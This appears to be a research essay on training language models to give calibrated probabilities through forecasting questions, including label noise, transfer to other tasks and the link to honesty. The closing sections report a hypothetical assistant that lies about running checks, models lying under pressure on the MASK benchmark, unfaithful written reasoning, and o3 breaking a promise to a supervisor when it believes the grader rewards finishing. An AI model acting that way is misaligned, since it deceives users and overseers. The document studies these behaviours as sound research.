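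In the best-known dispute, traders bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that he wore no tie and that the pieces didn't match. The token holders resolved the question as No, so a forecaster who correctly predicted the outfit but counted it as a suit could have received the worst possible score.

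Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found 558 disputed Polymarket questions, roughly a third of them about sports. The suit question accounts for at least a fifth of the nearly $1 billion traded on these questions, so a filter that keeps heavily traded markets would keep that question.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether language models could settle disputes. On 259 disputed questions, the best model agreed with the final vote 89.6% of the time. This agreement doesn't show that the model was right, because the voters may have been wrong. The models may also have found later reports, since the researchers relied on an instruction to search only for information from before the decision.

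Models could not reliably predict from the rules which questions would be disputed. On a test set where half of the questions had been disputed, the best model was right 57% of the time. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from later events, such as conflicting reports, and much less from poor wording. A developer therefore can't expect to avoid disputes by choosing clearly written questions, but can drop every question with a recorded dispute without losing much.

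Sometimes a question's format forces a wrong answer. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) mentions the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, where the organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners. Polymarket could mark only one outcome as true, so a model that gave a high probability to the other winner would have lost points for a correct forecast.

The recorded resolution time has the same weakness as the closing date discussed earlier, because proposed resolutions and disputes come after the event. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, therefore dates events by the first web report that satisfies the market's rules.

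### What a wrong label does to an honest forecast

Label errors change the probability that a proper score rewards. Suppose an event has a 99% chance of happening, and there is a 3% chance that someone records the opposite of what happened. A Yes can enter the data in two ways: the event happens and the label is right, or the event doesn't happen and the label is wrong. The probability of a recorded Yes is

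0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.9606.

The model earns its reward from the recorded answer, so its best report is about 96%, not 99%. In general, if the event has probability p and the chance of a flipped label is η, the best report is

η + (1 − 2η)p.

| True probability | Best report with 3% of labels flipped | Share of recorded Yes answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 75% |
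| 10% | 12.4% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 87.6% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 0.03% |

A forecast of 50% stays the same, because errors in the two directions cancel out. At the extremes, the model learns to forecast almost 4% for an event with a 1% chance, and it can hardly distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. If the model can recognise which kinds of question have unreliable labels, it will make this adjustment mainly for those.

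The 3% rate is realistic but not exact. Bosse and colleagues' check of 100 questions found two flipped labels and two missed annulments.

The formula applies to both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. For the logarithmic score, Paleka and colleagues studied a forecaster who knows every true probability and handles wrong labels more crudely, by keeping all forecasts between a minimum and a matching maximum. If all probabilities are equally common and 3% of labels are wrong, the best limits are about 5.7% and 94.3%. The average gain from these limits is under 0.002, because few questions in this example are near-certain. The gain would be larger on a platform with many such questions.

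The same errors distort tests. If 3% of the test labels are wrong, events with a 99% chance will appear to happen only 96% of the time. A model that correctly predicts 99% then looks overconfident, while a model that learned to predict 96% from equally faulty training data looks perfectly calibrated. Developers need a carefully checked test set to tell the two models apart, even if they can't afford to check the training data.

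If η is known, a developer can reverse the formula after the model has answered. But errors may be mostly in one direction. Suppose a resolver never records a false Yes but records No for 10% of the obscure events that happened. The best report for an obscure event with probability p is then 0.9p, which is about 89% when p is 99% and 0.9% when p is 1%. Applying the correction for symmetric errors would push the low forecasts below zero.

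Wrong labels may also harm learning in ways the formula doesn't cover. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with different shares of wrong answers. Accuracy fell steadily as the share rose. The loss was measurable at 20–30%, and no level was clearly safe. The models' written reasoning also became shorter. Those error rates are much higher than those in forecasting data, and forecasting models must cope with surprising outcomes anyway, so the result is only a reason for caution.

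### What is still missing

Long-range forecasts are almost absent from this data. Chen and colleagues' questions resolve in a day, and Bosse and colleagues' in about three months at most. Testing a five-year forecast on a question that resolved in 2026 requires a model with no information from after 2021, and models that old are much weaker. For events as far ahead as 2028, Chandak and colleagues could only check whether a model's forecasts were consistent with one another, which doesn't show whether they are right. Skill at short-range forecasting may not extend to long-range forecasting, because a forecast for next week can rely on things staying as they are.

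Rare catastrophes are missing for a different reason. If a model puts the chance of some disaster at 0.1% a year when it is really 0.2%, we would expect two disasters over 1,000 independent questions instead of one, a difference far too small to detect. If 3% of the labels were flipped, there would also be about 30 false reports of disaster. Models can practise on more common events, such as ordinary floods and local outbreaks, but we have to assume that the same reasoning applies to extreme cases. A question about a disaster that would end civilisation can only enter a training set with the answer No, because nobody would be compiling training sets after such a disaster.

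Some claims never resolve. Nobody can observe what inflation would have been if a central bank had acted differently, or look up a politician's real motive. Similarly, a forecast of what will happen if a law passes can't be scored if the law fails. People often ask AI models about causes, motives and alternatives, but nobody can directly test a model's confidence in such answers. Waiting longer and keeping better records will produce more outcomes for long-range questions, but it won't produce labels for these claims. A model can be well calibrated about them only if it applies what it learned from questions that do resolve.

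## Does calibration learned on forecasts carry over to other claims?

Some of the calibration learned on forecasts carries over, at least to short exam questions. The most direct evidence comes from OpenForecaster-8B, which Chandak and colleagues trained on forecasting questions. After training, it was also better calibrated on tests of factual knowledge and science. It is less clear what the model learned, because a model that lowered its confidence everywhere would also look better calibrated on hard questions.

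### From forecasts to exam questions

Chandak and colleagues tested the model on three benchmarks before and after training, without giving it any articles to read, and its calibration improved on all three. SimpleQA questions have short factual answers, such as a name or a date, and are hard even for large models. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. MMLU-Pro covers a wider range of subjects, usually with ten options per question.

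GPQA-Diamond is too small to measure calibration precisely. If its confidences were spread evenly over ten groups of about 20 questions each, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an expected calibration error of about 0.07 by chance.

The SimpleQA task is close to the training task, in which the model also gave a short answer and a probability. *Curating the Future* calls these benchmarks unrelated to forecasting, but that is true only of their subjects. About 45% of the training answers were names of people and 20% were places. Each training prompt contained a random number of article excerpts, from zero to five. If each number was equally likely, about one question in six came with none, and the model had to answer from memory, as it does on SimpleQA.

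Some of the training questions had answers that were known well before the event. Chandak and colleagues' examples include which country would host the COP30 climate conference in November 2025 and which African country would host the G20 summit that month, though Brazil and South Africa had long been known as the hosts. The researchers removed questions with established answers from their test set by hand, but the training set, with 52,183 questions, was too large for that. Part of the apparent transfer from forecasts to facts may therefore come from training on factual questions.

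Calibration carried over to science questions, which is somewhat surprising because forecasting skill carried over poorly even between kinds of forecast. A model trained only on free-form questions did not improve on Yes/No questions from Metaculus. On the 207 validation questions, training raised accuracy by 11.6 percentage points for world news but did not raise it for sport, and accuracy on football fell by 1.1 points. These groups had only 20 to 37 questions each. Calibration may have carried over better because a habit of stating lower confidence applies to any subject, while knowledge of world news doesn't help with football.

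### Using confidence to withhold answers

Better calibration does not by itself reduce the number of false answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer with 5% confidence instead of 80%, the answer is still wrong, and the lower confidence helps only if someone uses it.

The 2025 workshop-stage abstract of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that training on forecasts reduces hallucinations, or invented facts, on SimpleQA. The full paper claims, more cautiously, that developers can use the improved calibration to reduce hallucinations. It suggests replacing any answer whose stated probability is below 10% with "I do not know".

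Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 factual questions.

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 570 |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The rule cuts the model's wrong answers from 800 to 230, a 71% drop, and its right answers from 200 to 170, a 15% drop.

The best threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs c and "I do not know" is worth 0, then an answer with probability p of being right has an expected value of

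p − (1 − p)c,

which is positive only if p > c/(1 + c). A threshold of 10% therefore makes sense if a wrong answer does only a ninth as much harm as a right answer does good. If the harm equals the good, the threshold should be 50%, and the model in the example would give 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If a wrong answer is 19 times as bad as a right one is good, the threshold should be 95%, and this model would not answer any of the questions.

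A threshold of 10% lets many guesses through. Chandak and colleagues asked OpenForecaster for the official name of the actress Donna D'Errico's AI voice service. The model had no relevant articles, so it guessed "Donna Voice" and gave that answer a probability of 10%. The service was called "Call Donna D.", but the guess would have passed because 10% is not below the threshold.

Abstaining works only if the model's confidence differs between right and wrong answers. A model that got 200 of 1,000 questions right and stated 20% on all of them would be perfectly calibrated, but any threshold would keep either all of its answers or none. An overconfident model whose right answers mostly get 99% and wrong ones 90% can be more useful, because a threshold of 95% separates them well. But a developer would need questions with known answers to find that threshold, and might need new ones for each subject.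 If calibration carries over, the developer can use the same threshold on new subjects.

### Consistency on long-range forecasts

Chandak and colleagues also tested whether the model's probabilities for events up to 2028 contradicted one another. They used ten checks from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* and measured each contradiction in two ways. The arbitrage measure is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent probabilities. The frequentist measure compares the size of a contradiction with the random error expected in forecasts.

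The published results are inconsistent. The text of the paper's January 2026 version reports that training reduced arbitrage violations by 44% and frequentist violations by 19%, which matches an earlier version of the results table. The revised table gives reductions of 15% and 4%, as does *OpenForecaster*, a blog post by the same team. The smaller figures are more recent and safer to use. The table compares the changes in the arbitrage measure, where a negative number is an improvement.

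| Check | What consistent probabilities must satisfy | Earlier table | Revised table |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | "A and B" is no likelier than A or B alone, and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | −78% | −75% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then A is no likelier than B | −66% | −67% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same probability | −50% | −33% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | −47% | −31% |
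| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | −43% | −25% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the weighted average of its probabilities with and without B | −64% | −18% |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | −32% | +46% |
| All ten checks | | −44% | −15% |

Negation is the only listed check on which the two versions disagree about whether training helped. To see what the measure means there, suppose a model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, and a trader can bet against both numbers under a logarithmic scoring rule. The guaranteed profit is

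−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

which is zero when p + q = 1. Probabilities of 50% and 70%, which add up to 120%, give a violation of 0.043. For probabilities near 50%, the violation grows with the square of the gap between the sum and 100%, so an increase of 46% corresponds to a gap about a fifth larger.

The revised results look somewhat like those of a model that has learned to give lower probabilities. A model that answered 10% to every question would pass the paraphrase, consequence, And, AndOr and expected-evidence checks. It would fail the negation check badly, because its probabilities for an event and its negation would add up to 20% instead of 100%. OpenForecaster improved on all five checks that this model would pass and got worse on negation. However, it also improved on the But check, which this model would fail. A skew towards No in the training questions could have lowered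 OpenForecaster's forecasts. Comparing its average forecast before and after training would test this explanation.

### Calibration training on other material

More detailed evidence comes from training on questions that aren't about the future. Damani and colleagues trained the calibration-rewarded HotpotQA model described earlier on 20,000 questions. A third came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with only one, and a third with neither. Irrelevant paragraphs replaced the missing ones. Good calibration therefore required assessing whether the evidence was sufficient, as it does in forecasting.

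They then tested the model on six other datasets, covering trivia, short facts, school mathematics, competition mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science. The table shows averages over the six. AUROC is the chance that a model states higher confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 means its confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

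| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Model rewarded for accuracy only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| The same, with a linear probe | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Model rewarded for accuracy and calibration | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

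The calibration reward halved the calibration error on subjects that the model had not trained on, while the accuracy reward increased it. But even with the calibration reward, the error on those subjects was about seven times the 0.03 measured on HotpotQA, which the model had trained on. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on new subjects often remains high.

The same weakness appeared in a test that sampled many answers to each question. Only one answer can be right, so the average confidences in the different answers should add up to no more than 100%. The sums stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA. On other datasets they exceeded 100%, though by less than the accuracy-only model's sums did.

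The classifier and the probe are two other ways of estimating confidence. The classifier is a second language model, trained on HotpotQA to predict whether the first model's answer is right. The probe is a simple formula that makes the same prediction from the first model's internal activity. The probe's calibration error was 0.10 on HotpotQA but 0.38 on the other datasets. Even on HotpotQA, its AUROC was only 0.55, so it had mainly learned how often the first model was right there, which may be why it transferred poorly.

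Calibration error alone is not enough to judge transfer. The classifier and the calibration-trained model have similar calibration errors, 0.24 and 0.21, but the calibration-trained model is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues suggest as possible reasons that the model can reason about its doubts in writing, that it can use the same internal information that produced the answer, and that its confidence had to keep adapting as its answers improved during training. They tested only the written reasoning separately.

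Training on mathematics carried over less well. Damani and colleagues trained a model on 15,000 maths problems and tested it on trivia, short facts, common sense, science and HotpotQA. Calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.25, but AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.60. The test sets differ, so this is not a clean comparison with the model trained on HotpotQA. In another run, the model was first trained on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by a larger model. On subjects other than mathematics, calibration error then fell further, to 0.18, and AUROC rose to 0.66, but accuracy was 43.8%, down from 47.8% for the untrained model. The researchers suspect that training on the analyses caused the model to lose some of its earlier knowledge.

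### What might the model have learned?

Better calibration on new subjects has at least three possible explanations. The model may have become better at judging which of its answers are right. It may have become less confident about everything. Or it may have learned a better way of answering, for example by considering reasons for doubt before choosing a probability.

Lowering a model's confidence on every question would be enough to improve its calibration on hard tests. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence and is right on 40% of hard questions and 90% of easy ones. If it instead states 50% on everything, its calibration error falls from 0.50 to 0.10 on the hard questions but rises from 0 to 0.40 on the easy ones. A developer who tests the model only on hard questions will see a large improvement, although the model has learned nothing about which questions are hard.

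Training on forecasts is especially likely to make a model less confident in general, because its answers are usually wrong. OpenForecaster was right on 33% of its 302 test questions. In one of the validation examples, both versions of the model named the wrong agency for replacing a driving licence in Northern Ireland, but the trained version gave the answer a 20% probability, down from 70% before training. The lower probability is an improvement, but the example doesn't show whether the model recognised a weak answer or had become less confident in general.

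It is harder to tell whether a model has learned better judgement or only a better way of answering. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only accuracy, the model's stated confidence on HotpotQA had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. But the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, so the model had information about which answers were right that its stated confidence didn't reflect. The calibration reward raised the AUROC of the stated confidence to 0.69, perhaps mostly by teaching the model to report this information. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the other datasets the calibration-trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.60 for the word probabilities.

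The habits a model learns from forecasting may also depend on the prompt. In one of Chandak and colleagues' training examples, the model discussed how to "maximize my score with Brier score" and then settled on 60%. It might be less careful in an ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for a probability or mentions a score.

The explanations predict different results.

| What the model learned | Calibration error on hard questions | Calibration error on easy questions | AUROC |
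|---|---|---|---|
| To judge its own answers better | Falls | Stays low | Rises |
| To be less confident everywhere | Falls | Rises | Stays the same |
| A better way of answering | Falls | Stays low | May rise, but also rises in the untrained model if it gets suitable instructions |

AUROC depends only on the order of a model's confidences, so it doesn't change if they all fall but keep the same order. If a model changes every 90% to 50% and every 80% to 40%, its right answers still rank above its wrong ones as often as before. Researchers need to calculate AUROC separately for each benchmark, because on a mixture of school arithmetic and obscure facts, a model could get a high AUROC just by being more confident about arithmetic.

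The published transfer result for OpenForecaster concerns calibration on the three benchmarks, so it is compatible with all three explanations.

### How much could lower confidence explain?

Damani and colleagues' figures allow a rough answer for the model trained on HotpotQA. The untrained model was right 53.3% of the time on the six other datasets and had a Brier score of 0.41. If it had given the same answers but stated a confidence of 53.3% every time, its Brier score would have been

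0.533 × 0.467 = 0.249.

This would have improved the Brier score by 0.16, about four-fifths of the 0.20 improvement from training. A model could therefore have achieved most of the gain without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The remaining fifth came from somewhat higher accuracy and better discrimination, which is consistent with the rise in AUROC from 0.54 to 0.68.

The model trained on mathematics was right 50.9% of the time on other subjects, so always stating 50.9% confidence would have given it a better Brier score, 0.250 instead of 0.28. Its AUROC of 0.60 shows that it could distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but it set its confidence at the wrong level. The constant is only a reference point, because a model's accuracy on a new subject can't be known in advance.

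Damani and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward from that of written reasoning about uncertainty. The table shows the average calibration error of the models trained on HotpotQA on the six other datasets.

| Reward in training | Without written analysis | With written analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy and calibration | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The reward made more difference than the analysis. But without the analysis, the calibration-trained model's Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.246 it would have got by giving its average accuracy as its confidence every time. So the analysis seems to matter for making the model's confidence informative on new subjects.

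This experiment doesn't fully rule out that the result comes from a learned way of answering. The accuracy-only model had never practised stating a confidence before the test, while the other model had done so thousands of times. A fairer comparison would give the accuracy-only model the same kind of practice without teaching it which of its answers were right.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

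Another comparison requires no training of the language model. A developer takes the model's confidences on resolved forecasts, before it is trained on forecasts, and finds how often it was right at each level. If answers given with 90% confidence were right 45% of the time, the developer replaces every 90% with 45%. The full table of replacements is called a calibration map, and the developer then applies it to the same model's answers on SimpleQA. If the map improves calibration there as much as training on forecasts did, we have no reason to think the training taught the model anything more than to lower its confidence.

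A map learned on forecasts carries over to other claims only if answers with the same stated confidence are right equally often in both. If the model's answers at 90% confidence are right 45% of the time on forecasts but 70% of the time on trivia, the map lowers 90% to 45% and makes the model underconfident about trivia. A changed base rate, discussed earlier, causes a similar problem.

Even if calibration transfers from forecasts to facts, it may not transfer from facts to forecasts. Suppose a model uses the whole probability scale on forecasts but rarely states less than 90% on trivia. A recalibration map learned on forecasts includes a corrected value for 90%, so the developer can at least apply it to trivia. But the trivia answers provide little evidence about how to correct a forecast of 30%.

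Training the model directly has an advantage over applying a recalibration map, which replaces the same stated confidence with the same new number for every answer. If half the answers stated at 90% are sound and the other half are guesses, only a method that examines the question or the reasoning can separate them.

### The missing comparison

Chandak and colleagues did not train a second model on an equal number of ordinary factual questions, and Damani and colleagues did not train one on forecasts. Comparing the two studies' results can't show the effect of the type of question, because their starting models, rewards and amounts of data also differed. Chandak and colleagues started with a model that already reasoned in writing, while Damani and colleagues started with a base model, which had been trained only to predict text. The studies also shared only two test sets, SimpleQA and GPQA.

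A proper experiment would train copies of one model in several ways and test them all on the same unrelated claims.

| Training | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Forecasts, rewarded for accuracy and calibration | The effect we want to explain |
| Trivia, with the same reward | Whether forecasts teach anything that other questions don't |
| Forecasts, rewarded for accuracy only | How much the calibration reward adds |
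| Forecasts, with each confidence scored against a randomly chosen other answer | The effect of a lower average confidence and practice in stating it |
| No training, but a calibration map learned on forecasts | How far a simple correction would go |

In the fourth version, the model does best by stating its average accuracy on every question, because the score does not depend on whether its own answer is right. It would learn the format and a suitable level of confidence, but not which of its answers are more likely to be right. If it did as well as the first version on new subjects, the gain would not be due to better self-judgement.

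The forecasts and trivia used for training should match in number, answer format and difficulty. Difficulty is the easiest to overlook. If the model initially answers 20% of the forecasts and 60% of the trivia correctly, it will learn lower average confidence from the forecasts than from the trivia. The forecast-trained model would then look better on hard tests and the trivia-trained model on easy ones, even if neither had learned to tell which of its answers were more likely to be right.

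The test claims should be unlike both training sets, such as diagnoses from written medical cases and the model's predictions of whether its code will pass a test. SimpleQA alone would favour the model trained on trivia, since SimpleQA and the trivia training both require a model to judge its memory of facts. Tests with incomplete evidence might favour the model trained on forecasts. The tests should also include easy questions, to detect whether a model has become less confident in general.

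The test sets would need to be fairly large. With 2,000 questions, half of them answered correctly, an AUROC near 0.68 has a standard error of about 0.012, so a difference of 0.04 between two models would be detectable. With the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the standard error is about 0.038, and even a difference of 0.07 could easily be due to chance. Each kind of training would also need several runs, because results can vary between runs.

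The modified HotpotQA questions would be a good alternative to compare with forecasts. They also require a model to judge incomplete evidence, but their answers are already known, so a developer doesn't have to wait for events or work out what a search engine would have returned on a past date. Their main disadvantage is that the model may remember some of the answers. If training on forecasts does not carry over better than training on these questions, a developer who mainly wants calibrated answers about other subjects has little reason to use forecasts.

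## Does better calibration make a model more honest?

Better calibration makes a model's stated probabilities more reliable, but nobody has shown that it makes the model less likely to lie. Forecasting questions give a model practice at estimating how likely events are, but not at telling the truth when a lie would please the user or finish a task.

### Estimates, reports and dispositions

To rely on what a model tells us, we need it to have an accurate internal estimate of how likely a claim is. We also need its reports to match that estimate, and we need it to be disposed to report the estimate even when a falsehood would be rewarded more.

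Suppose a coding assistant trained on forecasts says its patch has a 60% chance of passing a hidden set of tests, and 60% of the patches it rates this way do pass. The user then asks whether it ran the checks it was told to run. It skipped them but says it ran them all, because the task only counts as finished if it did. Its forecasts are calibrated, but the reward for them would be the same whether it lied about the checks or admitted skipping them.

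| What the model needs | In the example | Effect of an outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate internal estimate | Present for the patch | Direct, on events like those in training |
| Reports that match the estimate | Present for the patch | Indirect, since only the report is scored |
| A disposition to report it when a falsehood would earn more | Missing | None |

Calibration training affects the honesty of a model's reports indirectly, because it compares the stated probability with the outcome and doesn't measure the model's internal estimate. Suppose events that a model internally puts at 90% happen 70% of the time. Training could correct the estimates, or it could teach the model to say 70% whenever its estimate is 90%. Both earn the same reward, though in the second case the model's reports are calibrated but no longer match its estimates.

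In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish truthfulness (stating what is true) from honesty (stating what one believes). They call a system undeluded if all its beliefs are true, so a system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful. They count good calibration as part of truthfulness in a broad sense, along with being clear and not misleading people with true statements. An outcome reward fits this classification because it compares a model's statements with what actually happened.

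Evans and colleagues recommend holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness instead of honesty. Anyone can try to check a statement against the facts, but it is unclear how to tell what an AI system believes, or whether "belief" is the right word. They also argue that a fully truthful system would almost certainly be honest. If a model were scored on the truth of everything it said, improving its calibration might therefore also make it more honest. But forecasting questions cover only a small part of what models say, and rarely what they say about themselves.

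### Why there might be a link

The simplest reason to expect calibration training to improve honesty is that a proper score penalises overclaiming, as in the example of the flattering model. If training weakens a general habit of sounding more certain than the evidence justifies, the model may also exaggerate less about its own work.

The reward also doesn't depend on pleasing anyone, whereas training on human ratings can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users even when they are wrong.

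There is some evidence that training a model to be sycophantic harms its calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared three models, one of them trained to be sycophantic. That model's confidence needed the largest correction, and even after the correction it had a pattern of errors that a model fine-tuned on neutral material did not have. This doesn't show that training for calibration reduces sycophancy, since a model could give careful probabilities when asked for them and still agree with users in conversation.

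Scoring forecasts against outcomes also discourages what Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. If developers reward a model for making a false claim but also require it to be honest, the model can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the claim. With outcome scoring, a convenient false belief about a forecasting question lowers the model's score.

Finally, people can test a stated probability in a way they can't test a phrase like "I'm fairly confident." Suppose a model says 20 times that it is 90% sure its work is correct, and the work is correct only 12 times. If the cases are independent, a calibrated model would be correct 12 or fewer times in only about one of every 2,400 such sets.

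Such checks detect habitual exaggeration well but often miss rare lies. If a model makes 1,000 claims at 90% confidence and 20 of them are deliberate falsehoods, the share that prove true falls only from about 90% to 88.2%. That drop is less than two standard errors, so chance could explain it, even if the 20 falsehoods were the most important claims.

### What models leave out of their stated probabilities

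Researchers can partly test whether a model's reports match its internal estimates. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developer trained by reinforcement learning on the OpenForesight questions. They trained probes on the model's internal activity to predict whether its answer would prove right. They did the same for two GLM models without such forecasting training.

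| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The forecaster was overconfident mainly when its confidence was high. Answers it gave with about 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those with about 75% confidence were right 44% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report".

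The evidence for Eternis-Forecaster doesn't fully support this conclusion. The probe was trained on outcomes and learned how often answers like these are right, so its good calibration comes partly from that training, not only from what the model knew. The probe was also no better than the stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. A calibration map of the kind described earlier might therefore have calibrated the stated confidence just as well. In a similar test on mathematics, with a model already trained for calibration, corrected stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

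The GLM-4.5-Air result is stronger evidence. The probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence did, and the advantage remained after Sarfati and colleagues removed responses whose reasoning had already given a probability. The model therefore had information about its own accuracy that its stated confidence did not reflect. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage was no longer statistically significant after a similar check.

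The forecaster's stated confidence, by contrast, was as informative as its probe. We would expect this if outcome rewards teach a model to report more of what it has worked out. But the models also differ in size and origin, so a proper test would probe the same model before and after training on forecasts. The AUROC of the forecaster's stated confidence also fell to 0.59 on questions from Al Jazeera, which were unlike those it had trained on.

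### Is the written reasoning honest?

A forecast usually comes with an explanation, and readers may take this as an account of how the model reached its number. Sarfati and colleagues tested whether it is one by removing a single news article from the prompt, 1,303 times across 354 questions. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than five points, so the article had apparently affected the forecast. In 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs with the same articles.

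The 23% may overestimate hidden influence. Each probability averaged only three responses, so some of the five-point shifts may be due to chance, in which case there was no influence for the reasoning to reflect. The measure of change in the reasoning was also based on similarity of wording, which can miss a small but important difference in the argument.

In the 107 cases, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time, which is some evidence that many of these shifts were real. Sarfati and colleagues therefore describe the probe as a lie detector, but it detects a change that the explanation leaves out, and an incomplete explanation isn't necessarily a lie.

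The model was much more open about misleading evidence. When the researchers added a fabricated article to each of 489 prompts, the model followed the article and mentioned it in its reasoning on 81% of the questions. It followed the article without mentioning it on only 2.5%. Auditors could therefore usually detect the article's influence by reading the reasoning, but the model's susceptibility to false evidence makes its forecasts less reliable.

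In another test, a larger model from the same family had to answer without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the same answer that it usually gave with reasoning, and its confidence with and without reasoning was strongly correlated (a rank correlation of 0.90). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Much of the written reasoning therefore seems to support a forecast that the model would have given anyway. An outcome reward does little to prevent this, because it doesn't score the explanation.

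### When a lie would help

On an ordinary forecasting question, the truth never conflicts with the user's wishes or the model's task, because the accurate answer also gets the highest reward.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models contradict what they believe when a false statement would be useful. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt puts the model under pressure to say something false, for instance in a press statement. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally, several times, to establish what the model believes. The benchmark counts a lie when the model's neutral answers are consistent but its answer under pressure is different. Accuracy is scored separately, by comparing the neutral answer with the facts.

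According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which also uses the benchmark, the examples cover six kinds of pressure, including requests for invented statistics and for disinformation. Another tests whether the model stands by a falsehood it has already told, which is close to testing whether it will admit a mistake.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among ten widely used ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 27% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63%. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87 across 27 models) but less honest (−0.60). These models are from early 2025 or before, so the lie rates are a poor guide to current models, but the finding that accuracy can improve without honesty is still useful.

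In a further check, the researchers told GPT-4o to step out of its role and asked whether its previous statement had been true. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdict 84% of the time. In many cases, then, the model had the right information and could report it once the pressure was gone. It lacked the disposition to do so under pressure, and an outcome reward on forecasts does not train that disposition.

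Some of these "lies" could be called obedience, since the model writes what its instructions call for. Ren and colleagues left out obvious fiction and role-play for this reason, and chose texts that could plausibly deceive someone. Whether or not we call it obedience, the model's statement contradicts the answer it gives when asked neutrally.

A developer could write forecasting prompts in which the user has bet on Yes and wants reassurance, while still basing the reward only on the outcome. Flattering forecasts would then earn less reward on average, so training would at least discourage them. None of the training studies described so far reports trying this. It also wouldn't address lies about the model's own actions, because no later event would show whether the model had lied.

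### How far trained traits spread

A habit learned on one kind of task can spread to others, so forecasting might still make a model more honest elsewhere. That depends partly on whether the reward teaches the model to say what the evidence supports or whatever its grader (the program that scores its answers) will reward. Both habits produce the same forecasts under a proper score.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell such habits apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.

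The copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result. So did tests of harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, though the increase in sensitivity was smaller and less certain on some of the coding tasks. Without the invented documents, the late version broke its promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table. The large difference therefore arose because believing that the grader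 rewards honesty made the late version keep its promise more often.

This would fit a calibrated forecaster that has learned to please graders. Such a model would give honest probabilities because a proper scoring rule rewards them, but it would break a promise in a coding task if it expected that to score better. We couldn't predict this from its forecasting record. Some forecasting data may encourage models to attend to the grader. The OpenForesight prompts include an explanation of the Brier rule and an instruction, in capitals, to maximise the score.

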